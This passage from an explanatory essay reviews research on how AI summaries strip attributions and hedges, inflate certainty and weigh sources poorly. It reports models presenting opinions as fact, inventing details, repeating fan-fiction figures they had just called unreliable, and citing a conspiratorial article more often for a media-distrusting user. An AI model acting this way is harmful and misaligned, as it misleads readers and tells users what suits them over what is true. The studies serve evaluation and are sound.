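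Fact-checkers need time to work, so new falsehoods are more likely to be in the second group. The NPR test may have missed this problem because NewsGuard had already investigated all 15 stories used in it. The test was also only in English. A study in *Nature*, which NPR describes, found that models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese, and that the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. Someone who searches in the language of a country where the press is controlled may get a much worse filter than the NPR results suggest.

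A credible domain can also host a false claim. PC1 usually gives every page on a site the same score, so a newspaper's investigation gets the same score as a sponsored article or a report of what a politician said. A summary could repeat the made-up ranking from the BBC article in which Germain exposed it, but leave out the few words saying it was made up. The reader would then learn something false, even though the source would score well for credibility and a careless check would find the claim in its text.

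### Where the two views part

The two views make different predictions about several things that researchers can test:

1. **What rewording removes.** Laundering requires summaries to lose phrases such as "a senator said" or "may". If models mostly keep them, readers still have some of the warnings that were in the source.
2. **Whether models weigh their sources.** ChatGPT's remark about Chinese state media suggests that they sometimes do. The warnings that seemed to stop after Germain reworded his page suggest that a determined author can get around it.
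3. **How much readers discount a dubious source that they can see.** If they hardly discount it, or stop doing so after a few weeks, a summary that hides the source takes little away from them.
4. **What readers remember about a claim's origin.** Someone who read the forum post may forget where she saw the tip, and end up in much the same position as someone who read the summary.
5. **How far summaries change beliefs.** The laundering view expects readers to give the product a lot of credit, but some people distrust text labelled as AI.
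6. **What links do to readers who don't click them.** Google presents links as a way to check an answer. They could also make an answer look as though someone had already checked it.
7. **Whether a summary can filter claims and still show how good its sources are.** If it can, readers wouldn't have to choose between the software's judgement and their own.

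## What happens to attributions and hedges when a model summarizes

The vinegar post came with three warnings. One stranger had written it, the stranger admitted that the relief could be coincidence, and the post was casual talk on a forum. A summary can lose any one of these and keep the other two:

- **Who said it.** "People on an anonymous forum report that vinegar before bed may stop leg cramps." One user has become an unknown number of people.
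- **How sure they were.** "A user of an anonymous forum says that vinegar before bed stopped their leg cramps." The remark about coincidence has gone.
- **What kind of document it was.** "One person who took vinegar before bed reported that their cramps stopped, though this may be coincidence." That could be a note in a medical journal.

The AI summary in the example lost all three. It also turned one person's experience ("ended their cramps") into a general rule ("helps prevent leg cramps"). A summary can widen a claim like this without dropping a hedge. For example, "Vinegar may help prevent leg cramps" sounds careful but claims much more than the user wrote.

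### Opinions that become facts

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested AI tools on a common reporting task, answering questions from a large set of documents. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They put five questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from a user's own documents and cites them. The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban to a point-by-point account of one Supreme Court case. The tools gave 40 answers in total, using sets of 10, 100 and 300 documents, except that ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

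Twelve of the 40 answers (30%) contained at least one hallucination, a statement that the documents did not support. The more common errors were overstating what a document said and leaving out who had said it; few were invented names or numbers. In one case, a tool presented a senator's opinion from a hearing as an undisputed fact about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues call it *attribution drift* when a summary states someone's claim as fact. Some answers kept a trace of the attribution, with phrases such as "is seen as", but did not say who saw it that way.

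The tools also made up details about the documents themselves, such as that an article was "written for a general audience" or that a filing was "intended for legal practitioners". Readers may therefore get false cues about a document in place of the real ones that the summary left out.

ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated in 40% of their answers, and NotebookLM in 13% (2 of 15). The paper's methods section lists 10 answers for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, but its results section reverses these counts. The rates are the same either way, because 4 out of 10 and 6 out of 15 are both 40%. Other figures in the paper suggest that the methods section is right. Flawed answers averaged 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT, and the five hallucinations rated "alarming" made up 14% of the total. Under the methods section's counts, six flawed answers from Gemini, two from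 NotebookLM and four from ChatGPT would give 36 hallucinations, and 5 out of 36 is 14%. The results section's counts would give 31 hallucinations and 16%.

The study is good evidence that attribution drift happens in widely used tools, but it doesn't show how often. The paper doesn't count drift separately from other hallucinations. One author did all the annotation, every document was about TikTok, and the tools date from July and August 2025. With so few answers, NotebookLM's better score could be luck.

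Developers could easily miss the problem because common automatic scores for summaries barely reflect it. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) tested two of these scores, ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, on a toy debate. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that two texts share, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meaning. Both penalized paraphrasing a speaker more than omitting the speaker or crediting the words to someone else. The fidelity check that found 11.0% of claims in Google's overviews unsupported would also miss an omitted speaker.

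### A hundred retellings

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had fresh copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash play the telephone game. The first copy received a text and was told to share "the important parts" with the next AI agent. The next copy saw only the result, and so on for 100 retellings. The researchers then asked for a version for a human reader. They ran the chain 100 times for each text.

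One text was an invented 195-word news story about the city of Riverside, which plans to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Robert Tran, a councilman who voted against the plan, calls the timeline unrealistic and says the budget is likely to increase. He points to a 2019 parks project that went 40% over budget. The researchers marked 26 elements of the story and tracked which ones survived. On average, 8.8 of them (34%) remained, in a text that had shrunk to about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 retellings, and almost none of the lost elements reappeared in the final version for human readers.

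Some kinds of information lasted much longer than others. In the table, the half-life is the number of retellings it took for an element's chance of survival to fall to 50%.

| Kind of element | Still present after 100 retellings | Half-life in retellings |
|---|---|---|
| Place name | 100% | over 100 |
| Organization | 50% | over 100 |
| Sums of money, quantities | over 50% | over 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7 to 57 |
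| Vote count | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| People's names | 25% to 50% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentages, quotes, durations | under 25% | 1 to 3 |
| Claims, hedges | under 25% | 1 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara list attributions among the details the chains removed, but they did not track them as a category. The nearest evidence is the loss of quotes and of references to Tran. The retold version that they later showed to readers says the project "faces significant risks", including a high probability of delays and "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". This version presents Tran's opinion as fact. It also omits the parks project and turns that project's 40% overrun into a forecast for the libraries.

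The figures for hedges are harder to interpret. The story had only two tracked hedges, one of which was Tran's "likely to increase". The retold version's "potential" still expresses some doubt, so a count of the original phrases could record that hedge as lost even though some of the caution survived. Claims also disappeared as quickly as hedges did. Dropping a claim along with its hedge doesn't make the claim seem more trustworthy, and the survival figures don't show how often a claim survived without its hedge.

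A second experiment measured tone directly. The researchers wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from "tentative observation" to "mathematical fact". The texts initially scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0 to 10 scale of assertiveness. After 100 retellings by Gemini, they had all moved close to 4.4. The most hedged texts had become firmer and the most assertive had become milder, by up to 2.6 points. Cautious researchers and cranks therefore ended up sounding about equally confident, which makes it harder for readers to tell them apart by tone.

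The other experiments found related losses. A text that presented three viewpoints on data privacy, with phrases such as "some observers suggest", became a list of trade-offs attributed to no one. By a keyword count, fewer than one of the three viewpoints survived on average. When there was limited room for four arguments about a policy, the more persuasive ones survived better, whichever side they supported. Emotional posts about moving to a new job became calmer. One that began "I'M SHAKING" was summarized as "the user" feeling both excitement and anxiety, which kept the attribution but lost the capital letters that marked the original as an excited personal post.

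### How people judged the retold texts

For each of the five kinds of text, about 200 people read either originals or retold versions. Readers of the original library story answered 81% of factual questions correctly, compared with 42% for the retold version. When asked who thought the timeline was unrealistic, only 1% of the retold version's readers chose the correct answer, Tran. The question as printed offered three names, so random guessing would have scored about 33%. The paper doesn't report which wrong answers people gave, but the retold story left out Tran's name and named only the mayor, so many readers probably attributed the criticism to her.

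Readers also rated the sweetener texts as more credible after they were retold. On a 7-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a heavily hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for a boastful one. The researchers did not ask readers how credible the library story was or test recall of the sweetener texts, so the two results together don't show that people trusted the retold texts more while learning less from them.

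The sweetener originals were also very odd. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives to sugar", and the other called their benefits an "irrefutable fact". Almost any rewrite would have been an improvement. The retold version of the second was one plain sentence saying that people use sweeteners to help them cut calories and manage their weight. Readers had good reason to find this more modest claim more credible.

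The hedged text is a better example of laundering. The model changed its "scattered observations" to "recent research", although the original mentioned no research. It also turned a guess that people's preferences might "shift elsewhere" into a statement that people typically make up for the saved calories later in the day. Some of the extra credibility may therefore have come from evidence the model added.

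Readers noticed some of what was missing. They felt the retold library story gave them less of what they needed to form an opinion, and they rated the retold privacy text as less fair to different perspectives. They found the sweetener texts more credible, but this didn't make them more willing to use sweeteners.

A search summary usually involves far fewer than 100 rewrites, so these experiments are better evidence of the direction of the changes than of their size. The short half-lives of quotes and hedges are the most relevant result because they describe the first few steps. But even in those steps, the model was writing for another AI and had no instruction to keep sources. Longer chains are possible when one model condenses a news report, another rewrites it and a third adapts it for a new audience.

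### Certainty after a single rewrite

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how a single rewrite changes the certainty a sentence expresses. They gave five models 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. The models paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the scientific ones as news and the medical ones in simple language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the original or the rewrite expressed more certainty. People often disagree about these judgements, but on a sample of 240 pairs the model matched the average human view better than a typical person did.

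Even when asked only to paraphrase a scientific finding, models changed how certain it sounded in between 37.5% and 64% of rewrites. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. News rewrites changed certainty more often, in about 75% of cases for the two worst models. Those two tended to use phrases from science journalism such as "Researchers have" and verbs such as "discovered". In one example, a radiologist wrote that extra space behind a patient's breastbone might be due to a chronic lung disease, among other possible causes. The paraphrase left out the "might" and the other causes, and attributed the space to the disease.

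Claude 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the medical sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. For the scientific sentences, most of the change in certainty came in the first rewrite, so a single summary can cause much of it.

Real summaries of medical records have the same problem. For *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) used software to extract 9,184 phrases such as "possible pneumonia" from 1,200 clinical documents, and sorted them into five levels of certainty. Three models summarized the documents for clinicians and rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models often kept the original level of certainty for fewer than half of the phrases, and they turned about two in five into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty did not fully solve the problem. The labels are imperfect, since reviewers found that the software had extracted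 only 82% of the phrases correctly in a sample they checked.

### One study that becomes a general rule

AI summaries of research can widen claims much as the vinegar claim was widened. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with the abstracts and articles they were based on. It checked whether a summary turned a result about a particular group into a claim about a whole category, put a past-tense result into the present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation. In one example, researchers wrote that a procedure on leg veins "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients. DeepSeek's summary called it "a safe and effective treatment option".

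The models differed greatly in how often they broadened a conclusion. Given a simple request to summarize 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 71% of its summaries, ChatGPT-4o in 48%, DeepSeek in 29% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 14%. Across the study, the Claude models' summaries were not significantly more general than the originals.

Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made most of them worse. DeepSeek's rate rose to 67%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell to 8%. More specific instructions seem to work better. Belem and colleagues found that prompts could reduce changes in certainty but not eliminate them. The two studies had conflicting results on whether making a model's output less random helps. Peters and Chin-Yee found far fewer broad conclusions at the least random setting, while Belem and colleagues found more changes in certainty.

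Peters and Chin-Yee compared summaries with the original text and didn't check whether the evidence justified a wider claim, so a broader statement isn't necessarily an error. Some of the changes they counted are slight, such as writing that coffee "does not" have an effect where the researchers wrote that it "did not". Many of the broad conclusions still contained words like "suggests" or "may", so counting hedges would not have caught them.

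### Talk that becomes an article

Speech has many cues that rarely appear in a formal summary. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) studied 74 long Japanese YouTube videos on medical subjects. One author had labelled 10 of them real and 64 fake, meaning they contained false or misleading claims that could harm someone who believed them. A small language model summarized the transcripts, and a second model tried to tell the fake videos from the real ones.

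In the summaries, casual hedges such as "I wonder" and "kind of" fell from about 4.6% of words to 0.9%. Formal hedges such as "it is considered that" became slightly more common, and so did institutional and technical terms overall. The summaries sounded less like someone talking to a camera and more like an article. They didn't simply sound surer, since words expressing certainty also became rarer.

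With the full transcripts, the second model mistook 1 of the 64 fake videos for real. With the summaries, it mistook 32. It also recognized 8 of the 10 real videos instead of 4, because it had become more likely to call any video real. With full transcripts, it was about 26 times as likely to call a real video real as to call a fake one real, a likelihood ratio that would be strong evidence. With summaries, the ratio was 1.6, which is weak evidence.

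The figure of 26 depends on a single mistake, and there were only ten real videos. The summarizing model, Qwen2, was small and is now old. The judge was another model, so people might have reacted differently. Still, the summaries had lost something that helped identify bad medical advice. Wake and colleagues suggest that the more formal wording made the fake videos seem more authoritative, although they did not test which changes caused the mistakes.

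### The reply that every summary drops detail

A defender of AI summaries can answer that summaries are supposed to leave out detail. Nobody can cut a 195-word story to 50 words and keep all 26 elements, and a reader who wants every caveat can open the source.

This is a fair defence of leaving things out, but a weaker one of keeping a claim while removing its warning, because a hedge such as "may" takes up only one word and "one forum user says" only four. Lack of space also can't explain the paraphrasing results, because those models didn't have to shorten anything and still changed the certainty of many sentences.

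Dropping a hedge can be justified if the summarizer has other evidence. If five good trials had found that vinegar stops cramps, a search summary could reasonably leave out the forum user's doubts. The rewriting studies can't test whether other evidence justifies a dropped hedge, because they compare each text only with its own source. They show that models add certainty the source doesn't support, but not how often search summaries that draw on several pages add certainty without good grounds.

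The defender can also point out that people do the same thing. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that people exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings when they report them in the media. The models' rate looks similar. A ratio of 1.5 to 2 implies that 60% to 67% of a model's changes raise certainty, which would mean that the models made about 22% to 43% of the scientific findings sound more certain when they paraphrased them. The studies used different methods, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that ordinary news reports are much more cautious than the models' paraphrases.

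Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles in NEJM Journal Watch, where specialists write for other doctors. The specialists' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the specialists' summaries. An AI summary may therefore be less cautious than the Journal Watch summary a doctor would otherwise have read, but it may be no less cautious than a press release.

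Those models are now old, but more capable ones still have the problem. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, gave current models 40 research questions from newly accepted papers. In ordinary answers, the models made these open questions sound partly studied and overstated what related papers had established. When asked directly, GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied, but it said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers. All six leading systems had such a gap, of between 30 and 90 percentage points, and across 22 models the more capable ones tended to have larger gaps.

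The models also recognized most of their overstatements when asked to check the full papers separately, so they can evidently work out much of what their ordinary answers leave out. Zyskind then built a fixed answer from each model's own judgement and its separate checks, and the share of GPT-6 Astra's answers that clearly reported a question as open rose from 8% to 95%.

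## Whether models weigh the reliability of what they summarize

A summary that drops "one forum user says" does less harm if the model has already adjusted for the forum's unreliability. For example, the model might have left out the vinegar tip, or repeated it only after finding a health service that agreed. Otherwise, neither the model nor the reader has adjusted for the tip's weak source.

### Fan fiction as a source of facts

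*The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy Test, is the most direct test of whether models weigh the reliability of what they summarize. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented 600 subjects, divided equally among US government agencies, famous crimes and natural disasters. Because none of them existed, a model could not have learned about them in training, so any figure it gave almost certainly came from the documents it was given.

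GPT-4o wrote those documents in the style of seven sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, the fan-fiction site fanfiction.net, and rambling conspiratorial texts with no author. In one pair, an encyclopedia article puts a disability institute's annual budget at $11 billion. In the fan-fiction version, a mother waiting for help with her son's care recalls reading that it was $9.5 billion.

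Every document carried a web address, and the researchers mixed in unrelated web pages as filler. The prompt told the models to evaluate the quality of the sources and discard the less trustworthy ones. There were three tasks:

1. Ignore a dubious source. Only one document contained the answer, and it came from 4chan, fan fiction or an unattributed text. The correct response was "I don't know".
2. Resolve a contradiction. A reliable document and an unreliable one gave slightly different figures, and the model had to give the reliable one.
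3. Write a factual summary. Each of two documents contained a fact that the other lacked, and the model had to leave out the fact from the unreliable document.

Averaging the published results for 4chan, fan fiction and the unattributed texts gives these error rates:

| Model | Repeated a lone bad source | Failed to resolve a contradiction | Used the bad source in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | over 99% | 17% | 31% |
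| Claude 3.7 (reasoning off) | 93% | 16% | 61% |
| o3-mini | 99% | 4% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 97% | 3% | 31% |
| o3 | over 99% | 6% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 7% | 10% |

Models did worst when the only source was a bad one, although this looks like the easiest task. Even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did far better than the others, repeated the figure from a piece of fan fiction 71% of the time.

The last four models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that such models did much better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this for contradictions, but less so for the other two tasks. Three of the four reasoning models did about as badly as GPT-4o when given a lone bad source, and o3 put more bad material into its summaries than GPT-4o did. Within the Llama and Gemma families, larger models were not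 consistently better than smaller ones.

The table leaves out Reddit, which Ahdritz and Kleiman classify as potentially trustworthy. Reddit is probably the closest match to the vinegar forum, and all six models used the Reddit document's fact in more than half of their summaries. Using such a fact can be reasonable, since forum users sometimes know things that nobody else has written down. But if the summary doesn't say where the fact came from, the reader can't tell whether it is reliable.

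The researchers also ran the contradiction task on 413 pairs of real news articles, each pairing a Reuters report with an article on the same subject from an unreliable site. They inserted a harmless invented detail into both, such as the colour of someone's shirt, and made the two versions disagree. GPT-4o failed on 29% of the pairs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 24% of the 150 it received. The models may have done worse here because two news articles look more alike than an encyclopedia and a 4chan post. Gemini answered "I don't know" 22% of the time, so nearly all its failures were refusals to choose, which are unhelpful when Reuters has the answer but don't present the unreliable site's claim as trustworthy.

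### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman report that every model could identify the better sources when asked separately, so an inability to tell the sources apart was not why the models failed. When they asked Gemini to explain one of its refusals, it wrote that the Reuters document was more trustworthy than the other, which would have been enough to settle the question.

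In its reasoning for one summary, Gemini first wrote that fan fiction is "not a factual source" and that it should use the document only if something else corroborated it. Nothing did, but its draft still mentioned that the agency might run grant programmes, an idea found only in the fan fiction. The final summary named one, the "Climate Resilience Grant Program". Ahdritz and Kleiman say that Gemini's early warnings commonly had less effect as its reasoning went on.

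Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested separately whether models can judge a source's reliability and whether they use that judgement. They asked 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told each model that a named news site had given a different answer and asked again. A model that weighs its sources should change its answer more for a reliable site than for an unreliable one. The researchers scored the sites with PC1, the same credibility measure that Xu and colleagues applied to the pages behind Google's overviews.

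The correlation between a site's reliability and the size of the change was between 0.02 and 0.06, depending on the model. Between a reliable site and an unreliable one, the change was larger for the reliable one 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A site's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability, though both effects were small.

When models were prompted to rate each site before answering, their ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with PC1. The ratings had a correlation of 0.46 with how far the models then changed their answers. The problem therefore comes partly from inaccurate ratings and partly from models not fully using those ratings when answering. Prompting for ratings raised the correlation between PC1 and the size of the change to 0.09, which is still very low.

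GPT-5 was no better than the older models at weighing sources, but it was much better at keeping a correct answer when a site contradicted it (92% of the time, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5). Newer models seem to filter claims mainly by whether they fit their training data, not by who is making them. That should work well for vinegar and leg cramps, which people have written about for years, but it can't work for a product launched last week.

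AI agents that research a question over many steps have a similar problem. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them, including Gemini Deep Research, on material that other models consistently classified as misleading. The agents still adopted some of its false conclusions. Checks before and after the research reduced the problem but did not remove it.

### Government agencies, newspapers and strangers

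Real sources are hard to compare because a model may have learned something about each one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) avoided this problem in *Whose Facts Win?* by inventing both the sources and the facts. They tested 13 open-weight models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each question came with two tables about a fictional person, building or event. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible.

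The researchers first showed a model the two tables without sources and recorded the probability it assigned to each answer. Then they attributed each table to an invented source and looked at the change:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources − probability of answer A without sources

If attributing table A to a government agency and table B to a social media user raises the probability that the model picks A from 50% to 70%, the sources account for 20 percentage points. The team showed every pair in both orders so that a tendency to pick the first or last table would cancel out. Since the tables had the same format, writing style could not affect the result.

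All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Overall, they favoured government agencies most, then newspapers, and named individuals and social media users least. Eleven favoured both kinds of institution over both kinds of individual. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. The models in the study by Ashkinaze and colleagues responded to popularity in a similar way.

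That order would make a reasonable rule of thumb, and it suggests that models don't ignore sources altogether. But the preference could be very weak. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, favored a government agency over a social media user by only 3.4 points. Most models also usually chose one of the two answers even when they could answer "Can't be answered", although two equally plausible tables gave them little basis for choosing.

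The team also asked the models which of two sources was more credible. Across 195 combinations of a model and a pair of source types, the stated preference usually matched the one the model had acted on, and was stronger. In 38 combinations, it was significantly reversed. A developer who asks a model which sources it considers credible could therefore be misled about which ones it will favor in its answers.

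### The same claim twice

Schuster and colleagues then put the strongest source, a government agency, against the weakest, a social media user, and repeated the user's table, attributing the second copy to the same user. Nothing else changed. All the models now favoured the user's version, and the repetition moved their preference by 30 points on average.

Identical tables from two different users moved the preference by 34 points, only slightly more. But when the researchers printed the table once and named both users above it, the preference moved by just 6 points, and the models still favored the government. The shift therefore depended mostly on how often the text appeared, and hardly at all on how many people supported it.

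This is nearly the reverse of what Bayes' rule requires. In the vinegar example, one forum recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Recommendations from two users who had tried vinegar independently would have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. If a second page copied one user's post, the ratio would still be 1.5, because the copy adds no evidence. Websites often copy from each other, so a summarizer that reads ten pages may be reading the same claim ten times. The result also fits Germain's guess that his hot dog title survived a challenge because more pages repeated it.

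Telling the models to assess each source's credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original order of preference. Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B to answer questions containing a repeated table as the original model would have answered without the repetition. A smaller part of the training kept its other answers from changing. They trained it on newspapers and individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media users, so the model had to apply what it learned to new kinds of source.

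The training, combined with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition by 78%, from 33.2 points to 7.2, when the model chose between a government agency and a social media user. When the choice was between the agency and a repeated table with no source, the effect fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency.

This fixes one specific error. The model was trained to match the original model's preferences, so the training can't correct a model that favours the wrong sources to begin with. Schuster and colleagues trained only one small model, and all their questions were multiple choice and allowed no reasoning before the answer. They also point out that removing duplicates is much harder in a real collection of web pages than in a pair of tables.

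### Why this is hard for a model

People usually want a model to follow the text they supply. Someone who uploads a contract and asks when it expires wants the date in the contract, even if the model has reason to think that most such contracts run longer. A model that constantly second-guessed its documents would be useless for most office work. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) accounts for this in its benchmark, which asks each question with no added text, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text, so a model can't do well just by ignoring the added text.

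A model can take a contradiction between sources as a sign that something is wrong, but it has no such sign when it sees only one bad source. This would explain why o3 failed on only 6% of the contradictions but repeated almost every lone source. Commercial search products have the same difficulty. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) published a single page on each of 56 invented topics, and only 26.8% of the material that the products took from those pages came with a warning.

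The SMeL Test may make the models look somewhat worse than they are. The prompt for its question tasks limited them to "nothing but the answer" or "I don't know", so they could not give the most useful response, which was that a story on fanfiction.net puts the budget at $9.5 billion and no better source is available. The summary task let them write more, but any mention of the bad source's fact was scored as an error, so naming the source would apparently not have helped. Models also sometimes suspected that the subjects were fictional. They still should not state a figure from fan fiction as fact, but they might do better in a product that lets them explain themselves.

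Training is another likely cause. Ahdritz and Kleiman note that models learn from huge amounts of text that isn't labeled by source, and that they rarely see several documents on the same subject together. Models may learn what a crank sounds like, but little in their training would teach them that the crank's figures are less reliable than an encyclopedia's. Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest including web addresses in the training text.

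Models may be swayed by a source even when told it is worthless. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small reasoning models multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (C)". The dog's opinion made the models more likely to choose C, about as much as a friend's did, though less than a professor's. In another test, the researchers told two of the models how often the source was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so its hint should change nothing. A hint from a source that is never right should rule out the suggested answer. In both cases, the hint still pushed the models towards that answer. Warnings not to trust a source weakened this effect but didn't eliminate it.

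### Models of late 2026

Developers have since replaced the models evaluated in the SMeL Test with newer ones, and nobody appears to have published SMeL Test results for the leading models of late 2026. The open-weight models in *Whose Facts Win?* are also several generations old. The error rates above are therefore not reliable estimates for today's products.

The closest recent evidence is more encouraging. In October 2026, Hagar gave six current models five questions about the US midterm elections (*From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, 2026). Each question came with ten fixed search results, one of which made a false or conspiratorial claim. The models could open any of the pages. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna never cited the bad article in 1,500 answers. Among Anthropic's models, Fable 5.1 cited it in 6% of answers, Opus 5.5 in 24% and Sonnet 5.5 in 26%.

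Those last figures look high partly because the Anthropic models cited about seven of the ten results in a typical answer. Random picking would have put the bad article in roughly two-thirds of their answers. OpenAI's models cited about three results each, so random picking would have included it nearly 30% of the time. All six models were clearly selecting against it. Hagar counted citations whether or not the answer endorsed the article, so some may have been there to rebut it.

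A model's choice of sources could depend on the user. When Hagar repeated the questions with a stored note saying that the user distrusts mainstream media and is developing a theory about the integrity of the election, Opus 5.5 cited the bad article in 54% of its answers. It was therefore least selective with the kind of person most likely to believe the article. No other model showed a statistically clear change.

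Five bad articles about one election are a small sample, and the models had nine other results to use, so they did not have to decide what to do when their only source was bad. Other tests are less encouraging. In *DRNOISE* (2026), adding one plausible document with a wrong answer to a set of truthful records cut the accuracy of a research agent running GPT-5.4 by 48 percentage points. *CIVI* (2026), which tested search agents on civic information, found little evidence that more capable models cite a larger share of official government pages.

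Recent models can respond strongly to the name of a source, but not always for good reasons. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, choose products, hotels and academic papers from search results. Most favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia, even when the hotels met the same requirements. The study also examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one of them. Models chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, but only 2% of the time when the sites were reversed. Changing only the site's name on an item changed how often the models picked it. Choosing a hotel is different from judging a claim, but a model that uses names as a shortcut could also reject a good claim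 because it appeared on a site the model disfavours.

### The filtering rate for the vinegar tip

In the vinegar example, the woman's 69% belief was fully justified only if the summarizer was six times as likely to pass on a true claim from the forum as a false one. The SMeL results suggest its selectivity depends heavily on what else it finds.

Suppose the model also finds a health service's page that is right about vinegar. If the tip is false, the two sources contradict each other, and GPT-4o failed on 17% of such contradictions. If the health service confirms the tip, assume the model repeats it 95% of the time (an invented figure). The model is then 95/17, or about 5.6, times as likely to repeat the tip if it is true as if it is false. The woman should therefore be about 68% confident in the tip, which is almost exactly how confident she is. With o4-mini's error rate, she should be about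 91% confident, so she would be too cautious.

If the forum post is the only page on the subject and GPT-4o learned nothing about the subject in training, the model would repeat the tip almost every time, true or false. The woman would then be 42 points too confident, as in the earlier case with no filtering.

Gemini 2.5 Pro ignores about half of the lone bad sources, but this would help her less than it seems to. If it ignores true and false tips equally often, the tips it passes on are no more likely to be true than before. Ignoring some of these sources does improve the product as a whole. Suppose a summarizer finds 100 claims on hospital websites, 90% of them true, and 100 on forums, 27% of them true. If it passes on every claim, about 59% of what readers see is true. That rises to 69% if it drops half of the forum claims, and to 84% if it drops nine out of ten.

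In that last case, a reader who can't see the sources and has learned from experience how reliable the product is will be 84% confident in each claim. Ten forum claims reach her instead of 100, but each is still only 27% likely to be true. She is therefore 57 points too confident in each one, compared with about 31 when the product filtered nothing. Filtering by source makes laundered claims rarer, but it also gives readers more reason to trust the product, so they are more overconfident in each laundered claim that gets through.

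## How far readers discount a dubious source, and for how long

The laundering argument works only if people believe a claim less when they can see it comes from a weak source, such as the anonymous forum in the vinegar example. Psychologists have tested this since the mid-twentieth century, mostly by showing people the same kind of message attributed to different sources.

### One article, two kinds of author

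Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave people articles on four subjects: atomic submarines, a steel shortage, antihistamines and the future of cinemas. Some readers saw an article attributed to a trustworthy source, and others saw the same article attributed to an untrustworthy one. The researchers measured readers' opinions straight afterwards and again four weeks later.

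Later researchers usually report such results as *d*, which allows them to compare experiments that used different rating scales:

d = (average agreement with the credible source − average agreement with the dubious source) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people within a group differ from one another. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points, a *d* of 0.4 means the credible source added 8 points.

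Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel (2010), in *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes*, worked out *d* for each of the four articles:

| Subject | Right after reading | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic submarines | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Steel shortage | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Antihistamines | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Future of cinemas | 0.03 | −0.03 |

The average is 0.42 at first and 0.08 after four weeks. Only 61 people contributed to each row, and only the first result for submarines is clearly different from zero on its own. But later experiments have mostly found the same thing, that the source matters at first and then much less.

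### How much a dubious source takes away

Kumkale and colleagues combined 53 sets of results from 4,502 people. Right after the message, the credible source had an advantage of 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical method. About two weeks later, the advantage was 0.21 or 0.23. With an advantage of 0.42, a randomly chosen reader who saw the credible source would agree with the message more than a randomly chosen reader who saw the less credible one about 62% of the time. If the source made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

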